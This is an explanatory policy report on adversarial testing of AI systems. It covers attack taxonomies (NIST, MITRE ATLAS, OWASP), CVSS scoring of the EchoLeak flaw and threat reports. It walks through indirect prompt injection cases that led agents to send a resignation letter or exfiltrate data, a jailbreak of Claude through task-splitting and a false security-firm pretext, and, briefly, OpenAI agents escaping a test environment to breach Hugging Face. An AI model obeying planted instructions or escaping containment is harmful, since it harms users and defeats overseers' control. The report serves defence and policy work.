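# Adversarial testing of AI systems as a requirement in cybersecurity policy

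## What is adversarial testing of an AI system?

Adversarial testing of an AI system means attacking it, with the owner's permission, to find and fix weaknesses before someone hostile finds them. Many people call this red teaming when the target is an AI model. The practice comes from computer security, where organisations have long hired specialists to break into their own networks. Since 2023, governments have started to write it into their AI policies, sometimes as a requirement and sometimes only as advice.

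OpenAI's web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has an agent mode in which the software opens pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an adversarial test of this mode from December 2025. The attacker put an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the email during this task, followed its instructions and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

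The attacker was a second AI model that OpenAI had trained to look for attacks of this kind, and no real employee resigned. OpenAI used the result to harden the browser. All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, which does not include how often the attack worked.

The AI model in this case is the trained network that takes in text and produces text. It cannot send a letter on its own. The AI system is the model together with its prompts, data, tools, permissions and software, which in this case include the browser, the inbox and the accounts where the user has logged in. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending mail. The attacker could be anyone who knows the user's email address. Testers write such assumptions down in a threat model, a description of who might attack, with what access and skill, and for what purpose.

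*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs a similar weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that businesses were already using and that has access to an employee's mail and files. The attacker in its threat model has no account at the company and cannot query Copilot, but can email an employee who will eventually ask Copilot about something. Such an email could get internal data out of the company without the employee clicking on anything. Researchers at the firm Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and told Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May, a month before the details became public. Microsoft said it knew of no use of the flaw against customers.

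*EchoLeak* also shows why the word "system" matters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares the Copilot flaw with a similar one in a ChatGPT research tool with access to Gmail, and points out that every component in such an attack chain can look legitimate on its own. Receiving mail is normal, and so is looking up a document that the employee is allowed to open. A tester who examined only the model would have seen only part of the chain, because the data left through the software around it.

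### The main attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the usual terms. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. For instance, altered images have caused vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. In data poisoning, which usually happens earlier, the attacker tampers with training data, or with data that the system stores, so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants, for instance whenever a chosen phrase appears. In model extraction, the attacker sends queries to a model to work out details of its architecture or parameters.

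A jailbreak is user input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. Prompt injection exploits the fact that developers build prompts by joining their own instructions to untrusted text, where an attacker can put other instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's user and types the instructions in. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts them in material that the system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the user is the victim. The resignation email was an indirect injection. The terms overlap, since a user can inject instructions to jailbreak a model, and organizations classify and rate the attacks differently.

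### Five practices that policy texts confuse

Policy texts often use the names of several security practices interchangeably, but the practices differ in what the testers do and what the owner learns.

| Practice | What happens | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanning | A program compares software and settings with a list of known flaws | Does this system contain a flaw that someone has already catalogued? |
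| Penetration test | Specialists try, for a limited time, to break into a defined system and list the ways in | By what routes could a skilled person get in? |
| Red-team exercise | A team imitates an adversary with a goal, often without warning the defenders, and may deceive staff or enter buildings | Could this adversary reach the goal, and would the defenders notice in time? |
| Adversarial testing of a model | People or programs send the model inputs designed to defeat its safeguards | What can an attacker make this model do that it should not, and how often? |
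| Bug bounty | The owner pays outsiders who report flaws under published rules | What can outsiders find that the owner's own testers missed? |

A scanner would have found nothing wrong in the Atlas case because the attack was an email in ordinary language and matched no entry in a catalogue of software flaws. A penetration test covers only the agreed scope. If the contract lists only servers and login pages, the testers can report no problems without ever testing the AI assistant. A test of the model alone may show that the model follows planted instructions, but not that strangers can plant them in the inbox.

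The research literature has the same split. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025) compares 69 papers on conventional red teams with 99 on AI red teams. All of the AI papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the conventional papers did. But none of the AI papers reported steps that are routine in conventional red teaming, such as preparation before an engagement, scanning and vulnerability analysis. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what testers do under confidential contracts, so the divide in practice may be narrower.

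Sinha and colleagues want the two fields to merge, because an attacker goes for the weakest part of a system whether or not that part is AI. They acknowledge that others want separate disclosure centres and bug bounties for AI, because they think the technology is different in kind and that computer-security habits would impose the wrong structure on it. Whoever is right, a rule has to name the target as well as the practice. Otherwise it is unclear whether "annual penetration testing" must include attacks on the model, or whether "model red-teaming" must extend to other targets such as the email inbox.

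### Why AI differs from ordinary software

Ordinary software usually does the same thing each time it gets the same input. A language model calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, and the software around it usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. The same attack can therefore fail on one run and work on the next. If an injected email works in 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, a tester who tries it ten times has about an 82% chance of seeing it fail every time (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82). An attacker who sends it a hundred times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87).

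Mixing instructions and data is a deeper problem. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains it through an older flaw. Attackers used to type commands in SQL, a language for querying databases, into web forms, and careless websites executed them. The solution was to send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the text cannot be run as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as a single run of text and predicts what comes next. For example, a recruiter might ask a model to score CVs, and a candidate might hide a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview.

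Developers can lower the risk of prompt injection by marking the untrusted part of the text or training the model to give it less weight. Lists of forbidden phrases help less, because an attacker can reword the prompt. David C thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they fixed SQL injection. He would rather designers limit what the system can do once an attacker has manipulated it, and keep language models out of jobs where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

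AI weaknesses are also harder to repair. A programmer can often fix a conventional fault by rewriting a specific line of code, such as one that fails to check an input. A model's tendency to obey a stranger's email can't be traced to a single line in its parameters. Developers can retrain the model or add safeguards around it, but Sinha and colleagues note that many of the best-known AI weaknesses have no known fix, and that more than a decade of research on altered images has brought little progress. They also point out that this is a difference of degree, since some conventional flaws have no general patch either. Examples are Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and weaknesses in the protocol that routes traffic across the internet. Engineers manage both by blocking specific exploits and layering defences. AI weaknesses look much like these exceptions, so an owner who receives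 a test report may have to decide how to manage a weakness that no update will remove.

### Security and safety

Security means protecting the system from attackers, while safety means preventing harmful output or action, whoever causes it. A chatbot that gives a parent the wrong dose of a medicine has a safety problem even though no attacker is involved. A thief who copies a model's parameters has breached its security even if the model produces no harmful output. Conventional red teams, as Sinha and colleagues describe them, look mainly for harm to the organisation, such as lost money or reputation. AI red teams also look for harm to users' mental health and for ways to misuse a model against other people.

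Some tests cover both security and safety. A jailbreak attempt tests security because it shows whether a safeguard holds up against an attacker, and safety because the safeguard is there to stop harmful output. An injection test on an agent is similar, since the resignation letter was both an outsider's intrusion and a harmful act by the system. The difference still matters in law, because a rule about cybersecurity could well cover the planted email and leave out the wrong dose.

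### Where the term comes from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game used by the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the method to computers in the 1980s, when independent evaluators simulated attacks on classified systems. In the 1990s, organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work.

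When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they had a military or security background, as Majumdar and colleagues recall. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that point. Majumdar and colleagues see red teaming as critical thinking about a whole plan, beginning with whether to build the system at all, and they think AI companies have reduced it to attacks on a finished model.

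On 30 October 2023, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), or Executive Order 14110, gave an official US definition of AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Under the order, dedicated teams using adversarial methods "most often" do this testing, and the flaws include discriminatory output and unforeseen behaviour. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy observed that this definition goes well beyond security and does not necessarily require an attack. On that reading, a developer could satisfy it without anyone playing the adversary.

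President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The definitions section of his own AI order, dated 23 January, covers only artificial intelligence. But the glossary that Vassilev and colleagues published for NIST in March 2025 defines red teaming in almost the same words as the revoked order.

### How a requirement can bind

A statute can require everyone within its scope to carry out adversarial testing, and a regulator or court can punish those who don't comply. A definition of adversarial testing does not create that duty by itself. The statute's wording also matters, because "shall test" creates a duty and "should consider testing" normally does not. A US executive order is weaker than a statute because it mainly directs federal agencies and the next president can revoke it.

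A standard is a technical document in which a recognised body sets down how to do something. The European standards body ETSI has one on baseline cyber security for AI, TS 104 223, and David C arranges his advice on prompt injection to match it. Standards are voluntary by default, but they gain legal force when a statute refers to them, a contract requires them, or a court treats them as the measure of reasonable care. Vassilev and colleagues state that their NIST guidance is for voluntary use and creates no legal requirement or defence.

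A buyer can make adversarial testing a procurement condition in its contract. A ministry, for example, can refuse to buy an AI system unless the supplier has let testers attack it and hands over the results. Only suppliers who want that customer have to comply, and the penalty is a lost sale, but the prospect of losing a sale to a large government buyer may be enough to make them comply.

A voluntary code binds only those who sign it, and only to the extent that breaking it would hurt their reputation. Executive Order 14409 of 2026 sets up a voluntary framework that lets developers of advanced models choose whether to take part in a government review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out. It adds that those who join may face more probing questions about their red-teaming results, which gives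 a developer with bad results a reason to decline.

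## How are attacks on AI systems classified and rated?

Testers and regulators need agreed names for attacks so they can tell whether two tests covered the same ones. Most of those names come from three public schemes. NIST publishes a taxonomy, the American non-profit MITRE runs a knowledge base called ATLAS, and OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes ranked lists of risks. None of the three rates the severity of a flaw in a particular product. Security teams use a separate score for that, which was designed for ordinary software.

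### The NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues wrote the taxonomy to give the people who draft standards and guidance a common vocabulary. The six authors came from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the US and UK governments' AI institutes. They drew on published research, conversations with experts and their own work. In the latest edition, from March 2025, they classify an attack along five dimensions:

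- The type of system. Predictive AI sorts or scores its inputs, as a spam filter does, while generative AI produces text, images or other content.
- The stage of the life cycle, which is mainly a choice between training and deployment.
- The attacker's goal. The attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it work wrongly or extract private information. With generative AI, he may also want to get around the owner's restrictions on its use.
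- The attacker's capabilities. For generative AI these are control over the training data, control over the model, control over material that the model reads while running, and the ability to send it queries.
- The attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack he knows everything about the system, in a black-box attack little or nothing, and in a grey-box attack something in between.

An owner can use these dimensions to decide which attackers to worry about. To plant and use a hidden trigger in an image classifier, for example, an attacker typically has to tamper with the training data and later with the images the classifier receives. An energy-latency attack, which uses up computing power and slows the system down for other users, requires only the ability to send queries. A company that trains on its own well-guarded data but lets the public query its model should therefore worry more about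 energy-latency attacks. White-box attacks are less realistic because few outsiders have the detailed knowledge of the system that they require, but testers use them to find out how the system would cope with the worst case.

Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leave attacks on the surrounding computers and networks to conventional taxonomies. They don't recommend how much risk an organisation should accept. They don't claim to be exhaustive, which would be hard in a field that produced more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024.

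### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of how intruders behave in conventional networks. Both catalogues divide an attack into steps. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve in a step, such as getting in or getting data out, and a technique is how the attacker does it. When ATLAS launched in June 2021, it had 30 techniques and 13 case studies, and 14 of its 16 tactics came from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021). By November 2025 it had 84 techniques and 42 case studies, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*.

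Much of the newer material in ATLAS comes from industry. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project in which Microsoft, JPMorganChase, Siemens, CrowdStrike and a dozen other organisations helped produce more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, worked with MITRE on the first 14 entries about agents. Such firms see attacks early, but they also gain when ATLAS includes the problems their products address.

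ATLAS includes attacks by researchers as well as crimes. In one case listed in PromptRiskDB, a public copy of ATLAS data, researchers worked out what tools and files a company's AI agent could use. They then wrote a prompt that made the agent fetch a file of account owners and every record in the customer database. MITRE classifies writing the prompt as "resource development" and the two retrievals as "collection".

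MITRE now gives each technique a maturity level based on the evidence for its use (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). "Feasible" techniques have worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" techniques have worked on a realistic system, and attackers have used "realized" techniques in actual incidents. A "feasible" attack could still do more damage than a "realized" one, because the levels describe evidence of use rather than severity.

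Defenders use ATLAS to decide what to look for, and testers use it to plan attacks. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without constant human oversight, to find the techniques that attackers rely on most. Blocking one of these techniques may stop several attacks at once. Cunningham and Dotter report that the ATLAS project has written code for imitating attacks, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

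### The OWASP lists

OWASP became known for its Top 10 list of risks to web applications. It published a similar list for language-model applications in 2023, revised it for 2025, and has since added one for agents, dated 2026. Volunteers from companies and universities propose the risks and rank them largely by expert judgement. OWASP keeps the lists short so that developers can use them as a checklist while building a product.

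Prompt injection is first on OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications, as CrowdStrike notes. The first risk on OWASP's list for agents is goal hijacking, which the data-security company Sentra describes as indirect prompt injection. But OWASP ranks risks across many kinds of product, so its order may not suit a particular one. Indirect injection is a minor risk for a chatbot that never reads outside material, and its owner might do better to start with misinformation, which is ninth on the 2025 list.

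### One attack in all three schemes

Suppose an email assistant can read its user's inbox, search old messages and send new ones. An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions to find messages about a planned takeover and forward them to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of new mail, the assistant reads the attacker's email and forwards the takeover messages.

The NIST taxonomy classifies this as an attack on a generative system at the deployment stage that aims to compromise privacy. The attacker's capability is control over something the model reads, and he may know nothing about the model itself. The method is indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015). The result is "compromising connected resources" (NISTAML.039), which Vassilev and colleagues illustrate with an email client that forwards messages to an attacker's inbox. The classification doesn't include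 the order of events, the tool that sent the messages or whether anyone has done this outside a laboratory.

The NIST taxonomy can also miss part of a longer attack. Reddy and Gujral explain that EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw from 2025, combined several bypasses. The attacker's email got past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts, then used a link format that Copilot failed to remove, images that load automatically, and a Microsoft Teams address that the page's security policy allowed. Bypassing the filter is clearly within NIST's scope, but a security policy that allows the wrong address is closer to an ordinary software weakness. A tester who followed only the NIST taxonomy could find the injection and miss how the data gets out.

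ATLAS is better at showing the sequence. The table matches each step of the email attack with an ATLAS entry.

| Step | ATLAS technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker gets the email into the inbox | Prompt infiltration via public-facing application | Initial access |
| The assistant reads the email and follows it | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) | Execution |
| The assistant searches for the takeover messages | AI agent tools (AML.T0085.001) | Collection |
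| The assistant sends them to the attacker | Exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation (AML.T0086) | Exfiltration |

According to MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, the last step can look legitimate, and the tool itself may be legitimate. A defender who knows the sequence can choose where to interrupt it, for instance by making the assistant ask before it emails a new address.

PromptRiskDB lists the maturity of indirect injection as only "demonstrated" (in *Indirect*) and that of exfiltration through an agent's tools as "realized". MITRE rates each technique separately, so a "realized" rating for the last step doesn't mean that anyone has carried out this whole attack.

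ATLAS doesn't cover how often the injection works or how an attacker would word the email. CrowdStrike's own classification comes closer, with one code for the channel that delivers an injection and another for the style of manipulation. The links from attacks to defences are also incomplete. ATLAS lists two mitigations for indirect injection, but in D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, the page for the same technique, *Indirect*, still contains only a definition.

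The attack falls under prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, the first and second entries in the OWASP list for language-model applications. It also falls under excessive agency, the sixth, if the assistant didn't need to send mail unsupervised. Excessive agency is probably the most useful entry for a developer, who can fix it without relying on the model to resist every injection.

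A developer can learn little from OWASP's ranking about who the attacker is or how they get in. Direct and indirect prompt injection share one entry, although *Indirect Prompt Injection* (Aizen, 2025) matches that entry to the narrower ATLAS technique for the indirect form. A developer could type a few hostile prompts into an email assistant and mark "prompt injection" as tested without ever sending it a hostile email.

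### How a severity score works

When a researcher reports a flaw in a particular product, the flaw usually gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue and a severity score from 0 to 10. The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. For example, EchoLeak is CVE-2025-32711, and Microsoft scored it 9.3 under CVSS version 3.1.

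That version builds its base score from eight inputs. Four describe how hard the attack is: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether another person must take part. Three describe the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, each rated none, low or high. The remaining input, scope, is "changed" if the harm reaches beyond the component that contains the flaw.

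Securitricks' *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces most of Microsoft's answers. The attacker works over a network, the attack has low complexity and he needs no privileges. Microsoft also answered that no other person has to take part. FIRST gives each answer a weight, and multiplying the weights gives the exploitability:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

Microsoft rated the harm to confidentiality high (0.56), to integrity low (0.22) and to availability none (0). The formula combines them so that several kinds of harm count for more than one, but never add up to more than 1:

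1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) ≈ 0.657

Because Microsoft judged the scope to be changed, the formula for the impact is

7.52 × (0.657 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.657 − 0.02)^15 ≈ 4.72

The base score is 1.08 × (3.89 + 4.72) ≈ 9.299, which rounds up to 9.3 under FIRST's rules. Scores of 9.0 or higher are rated critical.

Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, scored the same flaw 7.5, or "high". They agreed with Microsoft about the difficulty of the attack and the loss of confidentiality, but judged the scope to be unchanged and saw no harm to integrity. With unchanged scope, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60, and adding 3.89 gives 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5. If they had agreed with Microsoft about the scope but still seen no harm to integrity, the score would have been 8.6.

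The disagreement about scope is understandable because Copilot has access to an employee's mail and files. One analyst may see a single system leaking its own data, while another may see one system reaching into several. Analysts had similar trouble with conventional software, and in version 4.0 FIRST replaced scope with separate ratings for the flawed system and the other systems it affects. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the version 4.0 score as still pending.

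### Where the score fits AI badly

CVSS has no input for how often an attack works. Version 3.1 rates attack complexity as either low, meaning the attacker can expect to succeed repeatedly, or high, meaning success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control. An injection that works in 2% of attempts fits neither description well, because the attacker can't control the model's randomness but can send a hundred emails almost for free. If Microsoft had rated EchoLeak's complexity as high, its score would have dropped from 9.3 to 7.5.

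The analyst may not know the success rate either. Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026), in *AVISE*, argue that a single run isn't enough to judge the security of a model whose output varies, and their testing framework lets users repeat each test under the same conditions. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, warn that a measured attack success rate is specific to one session and that an auditor may not be able to reproduce it.

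A bigger problem is that the harm depends on the agent's permissions. Suppose an email assistant can only write summaries. An injected email can distort the summary, which scores 5.3 because the harm to integrity is low and the scope is unchanged. If the assistant can also search company files, send messages and delete them, the same email could score 10.0. MITRE's *Tool Definitions* describes how attackers may find out which tools an agent has so they can pick the most valuable targets.

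Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, says a system is at risk when it combines access to private data, exposure to material from an attacker and a way to send data out. Two customers using the same product can have different combinations of these. CVSS lets each customer adjust a score for its own environment, but most people see the base score.

STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) covers another Copilot flaw with the same base inputs and 9.3 score as EchoLeak, so a customer can't tell from the score which flaw matters more to it. The same page lists a roughly 0.5% chance that someone will exploit this second flaw within 30 days. "Critical" describes how bad an attack would be, so even a very unlikely attack can be rated critical.

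The input for whether other people must take part is also hard to set. EchoLeak was a "zero-click" attack, so Microsoft answered that nobody else has to take part. But an employee has to ask Copilot a question that makes it look up the attacker's email. An analyst who counted that question as taking part would get a score of 8.2. Neither answer is plainly wrong, since the employee would have asked the question anyway.

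CVE records also name a type of weakness, and the type listed for EchoLeak has changed. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the record first listed command injection, while GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists a broader injection category. Both categories describe software that fails to neutralise "special elements", such as punctuation that ends one command and starts another. The instructions in the EchoLeak email contained no such element for a filter to remove. Willison recounts that the attackers wrote them as if for the human recipient and never mentioned AI. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also changed its assessment of the technical impact, from "partial" on 11 June 2025 to "total" three days later.

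OWASP volunteers published the first draft of an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) in 2025. It starts from a CVSS score and adds a rating for features of the agent, such as its autonomy, tools and unpredictability. AIVSS addresses the right problems, but someone still has to judge how autonomous an agent is, and there is little incident data to check those judgements against. Microsoft, CISA and the National Vulnerability Database all rated EchoLeak without using AIVSS.

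Srivastava and colleagues propose the smaller change of reporting two attack success rates. For a bank's chatbot, one would cover attacks that concern banking and the other would cover all other attacks. This would make comparisons between products fairer, but it would not measure how much damage the attacks do.

### Why the choice of list matters for policy

A law that requires a company to test its AI system against "known attacks" leaves open who has to know about an attack for it to count. If the regulator settles this with a list, the company only has to test against the attacks on it.

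The email attack shows how long it can take for an attack to be added to ATLAS. Greshake and colleagues published research on indirect prompt injection in 2023, and Vassilev and colleagues cite that work when describing the email client that forwards messages. MITRE did not add exfiltration through an agent's tools to ATLAS until September 2025, when it added the other entries from its work with Zenity. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak by then.

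A company that tested its assistant against ATLAS in the summer of 2025 would have found indirect injection on the list. A careful tester would then have checked whether data could leak by email, but a company doing the minimum could have stopped after testing for the injection.

The gap will keep reappearing because attackers continue to find new places to interfere. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* describes attackers who alter a tool that an agent already uses, including tools it reaches through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. A test that only sends hostile emails would not detect this. Relying on one catalogue is also risky, because MITRE added AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK, its general catalogue, in October 2026 (*Updates*, 2026).

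Lawmakers can cite a fixed edition of a taxonomy or the latest one. A fixed edition tells companies exactly what to test, but it becomes outdated and its errors remain. In June 2025, NIST acknowledged an error on an index page of Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy, which it plans to correct in a later version. Citing the latest edition avoids these problems, but MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, and with each update a private organisation and its industry partners would be changing a legal duty.

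A drafter could instead describe the result to prevent, such as an outsider getting the system to disclose private data, and use the lists as a minimum. This would cover attacks nobody has catalogued yet, but companies and inspectors would have to argue about how much testing is enough.

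## What do threat reports show about attacks on AI systems?

Security agencies and companies regularly publish threat reports on the attacks they have recorded. These reports contain plenty about AI, but most of it is not about attacks on AI systems.

### Three kinds of incident

An incident "involving AI" can mean three things. Someone may attack an AI system, for instance by planting instructions in an email that an assistant will read. Someone may use AI to attack an ordinary target, for instance by having a chatbot write phishing emails. Or an AI agent may break into a system without authorisation, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they escaped a test environment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face.

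Only attacks on AI systems show directly how much those systems need to be tested against attackers. A bank that receives more convincing phishing emails needs better email security, whether or not it uses AI. Agents that break out on their own raise questions about how developers test and contain them, but no outsider was attacking those agents. Sinha and colleagues compare such agents to malicious insiders, because the software itself is the adversary. In 2025 they thought such systems posed very little risk, but that judgement looks dated since the Hugging Face breach.

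Publications often mix the three, as Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* does. The latest edition, as summarised in Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026), includes a browser extension that copied people's conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek, North Korean groups that create malware with AI, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* uses "AI security incidents" to mean misbehaviour by AI agents, so the tens of thousands of incidents it mentions are not a count of attacks on AI systems.

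In November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a case that is harder to classify. Two months earlier, it had detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, and it believed with high confidence that the group was working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, such as scanning for weaknesses, writing exploit code and sorting stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work.

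The operators got round Claude's safeguards, which should have stopped the campaign, by splitting it into small tasks that looked harmless and by pretending to work for a security firm that was testing defences.

The operators used AI to attack the thirty organisations, and testing the organisations' own AI systems would not have protected them. The operators also attacked an AI system, because they had to jailbreak Anthropic's Claude first. The case is therefore good evidence that the developer of a capable model should test its safeguards, but it provides no evidence that a bank should test its customer-service chatbot.

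The "s1ngularity" malware of August 2025 is another mixed case, because the attackers used victims' own AI tools against them, but only after breaking into their computers by conventional means. They hid the malware in software packages that programmers download. Once on a programmer's computer, it looked for AI command-line tools such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI, overrode their usual permission checks, and used them to search for passwords and keys. Help Net Security reports losses of about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims.

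### What each report counts

The latest *Threat Landscape* from ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, covers all of 2025. Help Net Security's *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026) gives the total as 8,257 incidents. ENISA collected them mainly from open sources, and also used anonymised information from member states and partner organisations. Denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic, made up 51.3% of incidents, and unauthorised access made up 39.5%. These categories don't separate AI systems from other targets, so a break-in through a company's chatbot would presumably count as unauthorised access. CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 57% din atacurile cibernetice din 2025 asupra entităților din UE* (2026) reports ENISA's view that attackers increasingly treat AI as a target as well as a tool, but gives no figure for either.

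According to Verdict, the 2026 report from the American telecoms company Verizon covers 31,000 security incidents in 145 countries, of which 22,000 were confirmed data breaches. The main AI findings in Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) are that AI helps attackers exploit software flaws within hours and that employee use of unapproved AI tools has tripled to 45%. An employee who pastes a confidential contract into an unapproved chatbot causes a leak without any attack taking place.

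Verizon also worked with Anthropic on a study of 793 threat actors. The median actor used AI for 15 of the techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, according to Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap* (2026). The study describes how attackers use AI once they have adopted it, but it can't show what share of all attackers have done so, and it has little to do with attacks on AI systems.

Microsoft (2026) breaks down attacks on AI systems by method. The report covers July 2025 to June 2026 and draws on data from the company's software, cloud and security businesses. Its data on AI systems come from automatic records of AI workloads on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. In a summary for security managers, the report attributes about 90% of the attack activity observed in those workloads to four techniques: malicious links (52%), jailbreaks (16%), abuse of tools and agents (12%), and abuse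 of identities and credentials (10%).

Microsoft gives these figures only as shares, so they don't show how many attacks there were, and they don't separate attacks that worked from attacks that failed. It is also unclear what Microsoft counts as an attack. Its Azure documentation lists an alert for phishing content sent to an AI application, and explains that the sender "might" want to corrupt the application or reach other people through its tools. An employee who pastes in a suspicious email to ask whether it is genuine could presumably set off the same alert. If the 52% includes alerts like this one, it counts some harmless use as attacks.

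The closest figure to an attack rate comes from the survey in IBM's 2026 report on the cost of data breaches, in which roughly one in five organisations reported an attack on their AI models or applications. IBM has traditionally surveyed organisations that recently had a data breach, so the figure is a share of breached organisations rather than of all organisations.

| Report | Data source | Unit and period | Figure for attacks on AI systems |
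|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA | Open sources, plus anonymised data from member states and partners | Incidents affecting the EU, January to December 2025 | None in the summary |
| Verizon | Incident records from 145 countries | Incidents and confirmed breaches, 2025 | None among the headline findings |
| Microsoft | Automatic records from Azure AI workloads | Share of attack activity, July 2025 to June 2026 | Links 52%, jailbreaks 16%, tools and agents 12%, credentials 10% |
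| IBM | Survey of organisations | Organisations reporting an attack, 2026 edition | About one in five |
| Anthropic on GTG-1002 | Activity on Anthropic's own platform | One campaign, detected in September 2025 | One jailbroken model, used against about thirty targets |

### How agencies express likelihood and confidence

The figures from Microsoft and IBM are bare percentages. Government agencies also publish judgements in words, and their analysts try to distinguish likelihood, which is the probability that something is true or will happen, from confidence, which is how good the evidence behind that estimate is. For example, someone can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have little confidence in a guess that a secretive group will probably attack next month.

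US intelligence agencies use a scale on which "likely" means 55 to 80% and "almost certain" means 95 to 99%. British agencies use a similar scale, on which "likely" means 55 to 75%. Readers who don't know these scales tend to supply their own numbers, and some may take "likely" to mean 90%.

According to Professional Security's *EU Threat Landscape* (2026), ENISA thinks AI is "likely to further accelerate several of these developments", which include criminals, activists and state-backed groups increasingly using the same tools and ways of breaking in. On the American scale, "likely" leaves a 20 to 45% chance that AI won't do this. "Further" implies that AI has already sped things up. The forecast doesn't specify which developments AI will accelerate, and without a measure of speed it would be hard to prove wrong. It also has no confidence level, so readers can't tell whether ENISA has strong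 or weak evidence for a moderate probability.

ENISA follows this forecast with a firmer observation: during 2025 it saw criminals, state-backed groups and propagandists adopt AI, though often in a supporting role. Both the forecast and the observation are about attackers who use AI, so neither supports the case for testing AI systems.

In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that, in the period to 2027, attackers would almost certainly exploit the links between AI and companies' other systems. That forecast sounds much stronger than ENISA's "likely", but a handful of successful attacks anywhere would make it true.

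A stated confidence level can also apply to only part of a finding. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic's "high confidence" was about who the attackers were, not about whether it had found all the victims or whether Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work.

### How the counts can mislead

Victims may not notice an attack on an AI system. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* describes a hypothetical case in which a finance analyst asks an assistant to summarise a page from what looks like a trusted news site. The link contains hidden instructions, which the assistant reads along with the page. The summary is slanted or incomplete but looks reliable. No malware runs and no alarm goes off, and the analyst makes a worse decision without knowing why. An attack that goes unnoticed like this would not appear in ENISA's incident list or IBM's survey.

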